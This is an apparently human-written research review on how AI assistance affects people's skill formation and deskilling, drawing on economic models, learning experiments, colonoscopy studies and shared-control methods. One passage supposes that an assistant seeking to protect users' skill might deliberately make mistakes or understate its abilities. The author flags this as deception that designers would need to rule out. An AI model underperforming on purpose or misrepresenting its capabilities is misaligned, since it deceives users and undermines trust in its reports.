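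The drop depends on how fast the skill fades. If it faded two hundred times more slowly in this case, every improvement in the AI would raise output, and 95 percent of people would still be skilled when the AI contributed 10. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem to arise with advanced or recently learned skills, such as using a new programming library, and not with foundational skills that people hardly forget. They also find that it can occur even when people are fully rational and take the future into account, so better foresight would not completely solve it.

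### Fewer failures, less practice

An AI can also improve by failing less often, which makes a person's skill less necessary but harder to keep. Singh and colleagues call this the automation paradox and trace it to Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more dependable a machine is, the less prepared its operators are to take over if it fails.

Their model of a firm makes the mechanism explicit. The AI has an output level α when it works, and it fails with probability π. The firm chooses the worker's involvement v, from 0 (the AI does everything it can) to 1. For a worker below the AI's level,

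Next skill = s + (1 − π) × [v(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate at which workers learn. Setting the square brackets to zero gives the involvement that just preserves the worker's skill:

v = γ / (φπ + γ)

In the paper's numerical example, φ is 0.5, γ is 0.3 and the AI at first fails 45 percent of the time. The worker needs an involvement of 57 percent to stay at the same level. The required involvement rises to 86 percent if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. Keeping a worker ready for very rare failures therefore means giving up nearly all of the time the AI would save.

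The strength of the paradox depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn most from an AI that fails half the time, because they can both learn from its good work and practice without it. They also consider the case where workers learn only from being involved while the AI is working. The required involvement would then be 38 percent, however rarely the AI failed. An assistant might therefore escape the paradox, but only if it teaches people while it works rather than leaving them to learn from its breakdowns.

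In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a more reliable AI can also lower output immediately, because workers choose their effort before they know whether the AI will work. Suppose a finished task is worth 1, doing it oneself takes effort worth 0.2, and the AI can do the whole task when it works. If the AI works 75 percent of the time, a person with no skill still does the task to be safe, and it always gets done. If the AI works 85 percent of the time, the effort no longer seems worthwhile. The person leaves everything to the AI, so the task gets done only 85 percent of the time and the person stops practicing.

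### Different histories behind the same average

An average can hide how much skill individual people have lost. Frigerio and colleagues show that this depends on how quickly skills change compared with how often people switch between working alone and using AI. They call the ratio of the two rates ρ (rho). If the floor for skill is 0 and people switch regardless of their skill, the average gap between those currently working alone and those currently using AI is

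Skill gap = ρ / (1 + ρ)

In their simulations, about 40 percent of people use AI at any moment and average skill is about 0.6, whether ρ is 0.03 or 3. When ρ is 0.03, people switch so often that nearly everyone's skill stays fairly close to the average. When ρ is 3, people stick with one way of working for so long that most end up either highly skilled or nearly unskilled, with a gap of about 0.75 between the two groups.

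Long stretches make it easier for the population to return to low AI use. People who keep working alone stay good at it, so AI doesn't become more attractive to them just because others have lost their skills. In the example where the population got stuck between benefits of 0.33 and 0.93, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96 when ρ is about 1. Frequent switching keeps skills more equal but makes it harder for the population to return to low AI use.

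Skill can also determine who gets practice. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, skilled people are better at recognizing when the AI's output is wrong and stepping in. Beginners can't tell, so they may leave everything to the AI. If the AI is wrong 40 percent of the time, experts might practice on those tasks while beginners practice on none. Over time, the population can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

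### Where the models differ

The models disagree about whether a person's skill is useful while the AI is working, which matters a great deal to a planner.

| Model | What determines how much people rely on AI | What builds skill | Does skill matter while the AI works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* | Whether the AI has been doing better work | Doing tasks alone | Yes, because people can become better than the AI |
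| Singh and colleagues | A firm that plans two periods ahead | Being involved in the work | Very little for workers below the AI's level |
| *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* | How much effort still seems worthwhile | Effort | Yes, because it adds to what the AI contributes |
| Frigerio and colleagues | The success of other people | Working alone | Only for people who are working alone |

The two models also differ on whether people learn from the AI. In Singh and colleagues' model, an involved worker moves toward the AI's skill level but can never pass it. Huang and Vishnoi leave this learning out of their main version. When they add it, people who delegate everything keep some skill, but the low-skill outcome remains. If learning from the AI is half as strong as forgetting, those people end up with a third of the AI's skill.

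None of this shows how quickly real people lose a skill, or whether they adjust their reliance as the equations assume. Huang and Vishnoi chose equations that are easy to analyze, partly for that reason, and their example of how to estimate the parameters uses invented data. I put more weight on the feedback between reliance and practice than on any particular threshold, because the feedback persists under many changes to their assumptions.

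### Planning for power instead of output

The people and firms in these models pursue output, earnings or something similar. An assistant that maximizes a person's power would judge the same outcomes differently, and its judgment would depend on whether it counts what the person can do with AI help or only what they can do without it.

Huang and Vishnoi's model has two long-run outcomes. A person on the high-skill path reaches 1, while a person on the low-skill path delegates everything to an AI at 0.5. If those numbers are chances of success at each of sixteen goals, goal-attainment power is 4 bits on the first path and 2 on the second. A patient assistant would therefore have a reason to protect the person's skill even if it were certain to remain available. There is no such reason in the simpler break-even model, because its AI can already do everything perfectly. But with an AI at 0.9,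 the difference in assisted power shrinks to 0.3 bits, even though the low-skill region is larger and the loss of unassisted competence is as large as before.

Output can also recover when skill doesn't. In the invented example with beginners and skilled people, an AI that contributes 12 units results in more output than any of the weaker ones, although only 9 percent of people are skilled. A planner that counts output would rank this case best of the four, while one that counts unassisted competence would rank it worst, tied with the AI that contributes 10 units.

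Wages also give a firm a reason to limit its workers' skill. In the numerical example from Singh and colleagues, the firm wants workers to have a skill of only about 0.25 in the second period, half the AI's initial level, because more skilled workers cost more. Without the wage bill, the same calculation would have the firm fully involve every worker below the AI's level. A higher wage is hardly a reason for the worker to avoid learning. When workers can change jobs, firms may also shift their investment from the least skilled workers to the most skilled, whom they are keener to attract. A planner concerned with power would have no such motive, and if it penalized uneven power, it would care most about workers who could do almost nothing alone.

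The same penalty would affect how an assistant schedules practice. If people switch at random between working alone and using AI, the spread of skills that Frigerio and colleagues found across a population also describes one person over time. Suppose a fully skilled person has 3 bits of unassisted power and an unskilled person has none. Someone who switches often always has about 1.8 bits. In the extreme case, someone who switches only after very long stretches has 3 bits for 60 percent of the time and 0 bits for the rest. Both patterns average about 1.8 bits, but on the scale that penalizes uneven power, the second is only as good as a steady 1.1 bits. An assistant using that scale would prefer a little practice every week to a month of practice followed by a month of none.

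A planner with a model of how reliance grows can also influence it. Huang and Vishnoi suggest making delegation less attractive, for example by adding friction that discourages unnecessary use. In the trajectory where the AI's skill is 0.6, adding 0.09 to its apparent error would make the learner respond as if its skill were 0.5 and put them back on the high-skill path.

The assistant could get the same result by seeming less capable than it is. People in the model respond to how good they think the AI is, so underestimating it protects their skill. An assistant whose only goal was unassisted competence might therefore have an incentive to make deliberate mistakes or understate what it can do. Designers would presumably want it to limit its help openly, so they would need to rule out this deception separately.

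The assistant would also need an estimate of the person's current skill. Finished work is poor evidence of this skill when the AI did part of it, and the tasks people choose to do alone may be the ones they find easiest. Huang and Vishnoi recommend occasionally giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. People would lose some help during these tests, but without them the estimate could include the AI's ability as well as the person's.

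## What do experiments show about skill after AI help is taken away?

Psychologists were studying cognitive offloading, or thinking with outside help, long before chatbots. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* takes its definition of the term from a 2016 review by Risko and Gilbert. In some experiments on remembering to do something later, reminders cut people's errors by a factor of ten or more. But Florean and colleagues note that people tend to offload more than they need to, especially if they could offload in an earlier task.

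Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested what offloading does to memory. They asked 172 students to copy arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. Half the students had to wait two seconds before each look at the original. The delay made them look less often and memorize more. They copied less efficiently but remembered the arrangements more accurately in a surprise test. In a second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when students knew that a test was coming. In a third, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew about the test almost completely avoided the harm. So people can offload and still learn under some conditions.

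A chatbot can take over reasoning as well as memory. People who do badly when they lose access to it may never have learned the skill, may have lost it, or may be less willing to try. An assistant that plans ahead would need to know which of these is true. Regular practice could help someone who is losing a skill, but it may do little for someone who still has the skill and is unwilling to use it.

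The most convincing trials assign people at random to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the AI. But the AI users can score lower than the comparison group without having lost any skill, if the comparison group improved and they didn't.

### Learning less

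Some of the clearest evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from an experiment with programmers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) asked 52 of them to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both programs. After at most 35 minutes of coding, everyone took a quiz without AI.

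According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. That is a large effect for half an hour. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

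Within the AI group, seven people who only asked the chatbot about concepts scored an average of 65 percent, while four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. But people chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more motivated programmers to begin with.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may be less reliable, since some participants may use it anyway.

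Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but they then did 17 percent worse than the comparison group on an exam without it. (A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm.)

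A deficit can still be there weeks later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. ScienceAlert reports that the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85.

People who practice with AI help can still improve substantially, even if they improve less than people who practice without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes midway through the experiment, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. Then everyone worked alone. Compared with the start, people in the group without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute. The improvement was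 1.66 for people who had to give up a larger fraction of a point for AI help and 1.32 for those who gave up a smaller one.

Even the people with cheap AI got much better at the puzzles. The evidence that they improved less than the group without AI is weak, and the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. One reason may be that about 40 percent of the people who could ask for help never did. People who spent more of their time working independently improved more. The number of requests for help made no clear difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for independent effort.

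### Trials that found no harm

Other trials found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision. Students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain remained a week later. The essays they wrote unaided that week were also better in style and relevance. Fan notes that the gains went mostly to students who had used the AI to explain concepts, though this may again reflect which students chose to use it that way.

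Part of the explanation may be that a chatbot is better at explaining a topic than at letting people practice a task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers' quiz also covered concepts and Barcaui's students were also learning about a topic.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose in an email to their boss. Right afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI. Among people with less education, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. There was no significant difference among people with more education. However, the questions tested how well people understood the problem they had just worked on, which is easier than solving a new one alone. Cruces and colleagues do not treat them as a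 general test of skill.

Good performance with AI can be a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. The 111 people with an AI assistant ended with about 27 discs on average, compared with about 22 for the 100 people without one. In later rounds without AI, the first group had no reliable advantage, and those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse alone. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from the period when AI was available, they overestimated how well AI users would do.

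Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, don't settle the question. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT improved performance by 0.7 standard deviations on average, a large effect. Another, by Strohmaier and colleagues, found an improvement of 0.42 in mathematics education, but also substantial publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. Reviews that separate types of outcome find a short-term boost and uncertain transfer. Liang and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found that only 21 percent met minimum standards for statistical power, so many of them could easily have missed a real effect.

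*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, using data from a commercial learning platform. Students spent less time on math problems that AI can easily solve. According to Fan's summary, they also did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained and better on unsupervised ones, so some probably used AI when nobody was watching. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so some other change over those years may explain the results, but it would have to be one that mainly affected the problems AI can solve.

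### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on whether people keep trying after AI help is taken away. In the first two, people solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The sessions took about 15 minutes, and people could skip any question without a penalty.

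The table gives the results for the last three questions.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved by the comparison group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too high. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Together with a simple attention check, this removed 43 people from the comparison group but only 6 from the AI group, since people with the AI could get correct answers without knowing fractions. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short pretest instead. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping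 was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment also used a pretest, and there the difference in skipping was clear.

By a rough calculation, skipping accounts for a little under half of the gap in solve rates. People who had used AI also made more mistakes when they did attempt a question. In the reading experiment, they got about 83 percent of the questions they attempted right, versus 90 percent for the comparison group.

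The AI group probably did worse because many of them had practiced less. Ten minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to have made adults forget how to multiply fractions. The comparison group had just practiced on about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mostly used the AI to get answers, so they practiced much less. Liu and colleagues also suggest that once people get used to having answers in seconds, working alone feels like more effort than before.

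The people who mostly got answers from the AI did worst, solving 65 percent of the final problems, but asking for answers may not be the reason. People who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the comparison group, even though both groups had worked alone. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups did not differ significantly on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems.

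Payment didn't depend on correct answers either, so skipping was reasonable. The results don't show whether people would give up as readily on their taxes or on a bug at work.

### Losing a skill already held

None of these experiments shows people losing a skill they had used for years. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

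In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. That fell to 22.4 percent in the three months after, among patients they examined without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of deskilling.

A drop of that size could matter a great deal to patients, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the start of 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed up capacity, so the four centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that the records don't capture. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients'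 age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. One is that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, as it should have if doctors had become worse at spotting them. But the number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to tell whether that was chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

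Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. If they had become less attentive, the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or larger in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

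This is reassuring, with some reservations. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors were, on average, well over a year further into the study by the last period, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore wear off once people stop using AI. If so, it would be more like a lapse in attention than a loss of skill.

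Some other colonoscopy studies are encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and confirms that AI helps beginners while it is on, but does not show how well they do without it after training.

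*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that could separate skill loss from changes in patients or workload. Teams would start using an AI checking tool at different times, in random order, and researchers would then test them without it on comparable cases. Because the order would be random, a decline that followed adoption would be hard to attribute to anything else that changed over the same months.

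### The loss in bits

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would have to convert results like these into a loss of power. This is easiest with goal-attainment power, which, with ζ at 2 and no discount for time, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared success rates. If a person's success rate on every goal changes from p to q, the sum changes by a factor of (q/p)². The number of goals cancels out, which leaves

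Change in power = 2 log₂(q / p)

In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the comparison group solved 77 percent of the final problems and the AI group solved 71 percent. Putting these rates into the formula gives a loss of 0.23 bits. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.5 bits. The reading experiment gives a loss of 0.46 bits. By comparison, training the novice on the panel of buttons added 2.5 bits.

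The formula treats everyone in a group as equally skilled, but their skill varied. It also needs success rates, so it can't convert the quiz scores and standard deviations that most of the other trials report.

More importantly, it assumes that the person gets worse at everything. Suppose instead that fraction problems are one of sixteen goals, and that the person still succeeds at each of the others 77 percent of the time. The loss is then only 0.014 bits, which an assistant would hardly notice. But if the same thing happened to all sixteen skills one after another, the total loss would again be 0.23 bits. An assistant that considers each task separately could therefore let the person gradually lose a lot of skill.

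### From half an hour to months

The table shows how long people used AI in the main studies and when researchers tested them without it.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI | Random assignment? | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Right away | Yes | Worse |
| Cruces and colleagues | About 20 minutes | Right away | Yes | Same or slightly better |
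| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | Right away | Yes | Possibly less improvement |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Right away | Yes | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | One session | Right away and a week later | Yes | Better |
| Barcaui | One assignment | 45 days later | Yes | Worse |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | During those months | No | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 70 to 310 colonoscopies per doctor | After the AI period | No | No clear change |

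None of these studies randomly assigned people to months of ordinary work with or without AI. The trials that can show cause mostly lasted less than an hour, and the months-long studies can't rule out other explanations. Rani and colleagues found that people's accuracy on new items, right after using AI, declined from week to week over several weeks. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, their study had no comparison group without AI over the same weeks, so the decline may have had another cause.

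It is therefore unclear whether small losses build up over years of daily use. People might get steadily worse, or they might lose a little at first and then stay level. They might also learn when to put the AI aside. The theoretical models of decay need a rate of skill loss, which a single test after half an hour can't provide.

The AI in these experiments is also out of date. Most of the chatbots answered questions and left people to apply the answers themselves, whereas newer agents can carry out a whole task. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less with such agents, because they wouldn't have to think about what to ask.

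How quickly people recover may matter even more to an assistant than how much skill they lose. The second fraction experiment found a loss of 0.23 bits, which we assume matters only if the AI disappears. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing the AI each period, preventing that loss would be worth giving up about 2 bits of help once if the loss were permanent, but only about 0.0002 bits if the person would recover after one period. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after the AI disappeared, so their results fit either case.

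## Can an assistant do the task and still build the skill?

In the small model, the assistant could only give a lesson or do the task. Most real help is somewhere in between. A navigation app could announce every turn, or it could let the driver guess each turn and correct only the wrong guesses. It could announce every turn in the first week and fewer each day after that. It could also stay off during the drive and show the better route afterwards.

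Help of this kind is called scaffolding when a teacher fits it to the learner's level and withdraws it as the learner improves. The idea is closely tied to psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Scaffolding should suit an assistant that maximizes empowerment, because the person gives up less power than during a full lesson. Experiments can test whether people learn as much from scaffolding by varying the form of help and then testing everyone without help.

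### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the high-school mathematics trial that Fan summarized, which compared two chatbots. The trial had four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes at a Turkish school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

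During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. Both chatbots used GPT-4, but GPT Tutor was instructed to ask for the student's own work first, reveal as little as possible and never give the full solution. The table shows average scores out of 100, with the chatbot groups' scores adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

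| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The students with GPT Tutor learned no more than students without AI, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. The confidence interval for their exam scores runs from about 9 percent below the comparison group to about 7 percent above it, so the tutor may have modestly helped or hurt. They also believed the tutor had improved their exam scores. The students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

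The two chatbots differed in more than hints. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. GPT Base had only the problem, and when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers, it was right just 51 percent of the time. Students who used GPT Base could have done badly on the exam because they had studied wrong solutions.

Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. GPT Base's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical ones, although students should have found arithmetic errors easier to catch. The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

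GPT-4's errors seem to explain why students did so much better in practice with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. On problems where GPT-4 made no errors, the estimated gain in practice scores was 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor. Current models rarely get high-school problems wrong. If an assistant is judged only on how well students do with its help, there is therefore little reason for it to give hints today, particularly since students spent 13 percent more time with the hint version.

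### A button that reveals the best move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (identified in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*), isolated one small difference in design in a study of chess players. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 216 chess club members with at least a year of prior training trained at home for twelve weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

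Players practiced against a chess program set to their level. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, everyone received an alert in positions where there was an especially good move, but the alert didn't reveal the move. After moving, players learned whether they had found it, and if they had missed it, the program showed them the move and explained it. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

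Players without the button improved by 64 percent, and those with it by 30 percent. The gap remained when the researchers retested them weeks later. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, so even the players with the button probably learned something. However, those other members were not randomly assigned to the comparison group.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap. One is that players with the button practiced less, finishing 24 percent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have reduced improvement from 64 percent to about 49 percent, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

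Their use of the button also rose, from about 5 requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though players said they knew this would hurt their learning. Stronger players overused the button as well. More motivated players lost less from having it, but they still learned less than players without it.

The harm came from asking for help in positions that were challenging but within the player's ability. Asking in positions that were trivial or far too hard made little difference. This suggests that an assistant could do a large part of a person's work without harming the skill, provided it leaves them the tasks that are challenging but within their ability. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gap, because players chose when to ask for help.

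Knowledge at Wharton suggests limiting the number of requests or making people wait 30 seconds for a hint, but waiting doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook, then tested them without the book or AI. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

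Fischer and colleagues had expected the delay to help. The difference between the two AI groups falls just short of statistical significance, so it doesn't show that waiting is harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that waiting helps either. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available, while the others gradually worked it into their reading.

Constant access may have been harmless here because the task limited what the tutor could do. It could explain the textbook, but it couldn't read it for the students or show them the test questions. The chess button, by contrast, supplied what the players were supposed to be practicing.

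Explanations after the fact avoid this problem, because the person has already made the attempt. But people don't necessarily ask for them when they would help most. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. AI feedback on failures improved players' later performance and feedback on successes lowered it, yet players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. Players chose when to ask, so those who studied their failures may differ from the rest in other ways. The program in the twelve-week study automatically showed players the important moves they had missed, so they didn't have to ask.

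### Steering a learner toward useful practice

If the most useful practice is in the middle range, an assistant has to find that range for each task. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Proximal State Nudging (PSN), does this for tasks such as driving, where a person and a machine can share the controls.

The usual form of shared control blends the driver's inputs with an expert program's in fixed proportions. In the driving experiments, the expert's share was 80 percent. The blending keeps the car safe, but drivers can't easily tell which results came from their own steering and which from the program's corrections.

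PSN begins by estimating the learnability of each situation, such as entering a certain turn at a certain speed:

Learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The reward measures how well the task goes. Learnability is low if the driver has already mastered a turn, because help adds little, or if the turn is so hard that the driver fails even with help. For the racing task, Srivastava and colleagues collected 50 drives by novices, some with help and some without, and fitted a simple model to predict the difference. Estimated learnability was highest around the tight turn near the end of the track.

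Next, PSN compares several short paths that the car could take from its current position. It scores each one by

Score = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

and steers toward the best. In the racing experiment both weights were 0.5. Suppose one path has a learnability of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, while another has a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) The scores are 0.55 and 0.65, so PSN takes the second path, although an assistant that cared only about the race would take the first.

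Finally, PSN reduces its help where there is most to learn:

Expert's share = usual share × (1 − learnability)

If the expert's usual share is 80 percent and the learnability is 0.75, the expert's share drops to 20 percent. The driver is then mostly in control and can see what their own steering does.

The method estimates learnability without a theory of how people learn. In empowerment terms, the estimate is roughly the gap between a person's assisted power and unassisted competence on one task. But if an AI could do the whole task perfectly, that gap would be largest for whatever the person was worst at, even if it was far too hard for them to learn yet. So the estimate works best when the help is too weak to guarantee success.

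Unlike scaffolding, the last formula gives more help once the person has learned. A coding assistant fitted to each programmer would do the same. When a driver masters a turn, the turn's learnability falls and the expert's share of control goes back up. If the driver then got rusty, their unassisted performance would fall, learnability would rise again, and PSN would return control to the driver. This happens only if the system keeps measuring how well the driver does alone.

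Srivastava and colleagues first tried PSN with simulated students in Lunar Lander, the game Du and colleagues had used for their copilot. Those who practiced with PSN became better at landing alone than those who practiced with other kinds of help or with none. Two experiments with people followed. In each, ten participants practiced with PSN, ten with ordinary blending and ten alone.

In the racing experiment, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more laps alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with PSN as with blending. They improved even more for people who practiced alone, which counts against PSN because everyone was told to finish the lap as quickly as possible. But the PSN group improved more than the self-practice group at driving smoothly and following an expert's path, and had about half as many collisions during practice.

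In the parking experiment, PSN first guided the car to the starting position with the highest learnability. The PSN group improved most, but the differences were statistically clear mainly when people later parked from an unfamiliar angle. In that test, the PSN group's gain was more than seven times as large as the blending group's. During practice, the PSN group had fewer collisions than people who practiced without help, and the blending group had the fewest.

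These results are promising for tasks where practicing alone is dangerous. When mistakes are harmless, the racing results suggest that practicing alone may work just as well. But each group had only ten people, and the final tests came within the same hour. Srivastava and colleagues also kept the learnability estimates fixed throughout the experiments with people, so they haven't yet tested how well PSN adapts as someone improves.

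### When AI assistants step in

Ordinary AI assistants have no such estimate of what a person could learn. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as teachers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A smaller model, as the student, worked through 1,500 math problems, debugging tasks and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

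The models interrupted in 90 percent of cases, after seeing an average of 18 percent of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98 percent of the time even on problems the student would have solved alone. For comparison, 25 people did the same task on 30 of the brain teasers.

| On the 30 brain teasers | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted the student | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning seen before interrupting | 74% | 24% |
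| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Messages that only rejected a wrong path or confirmed a right one | 12.6% | 0% |

The models gave away more of the solution than people did, but full solutions were still uncommon. Their typical message left the student one small step to take.

The models may have interrupted early partly because they had no information about how the student would do. When Teo and colleagues gave them the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was correct, the models interrupted on only 54 percent of the full set of problems, and on fewer than 3 percent of those the student had solved. People who saw the same information about the brain teasers interrupted about as often as before, sometimes to praise a correct answer or point out a bad step that hadn't affected the answer. The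 models seemed to treat a correct answer as a sign that no help was needed, while people paid attention to how the student had reached it.

Telling the models to interrupt only when necessary didn't change the results much. Their help raised the student's success rate by 20 percentage points on the problems where they stepped in, so the interruptions were justified by that standard.

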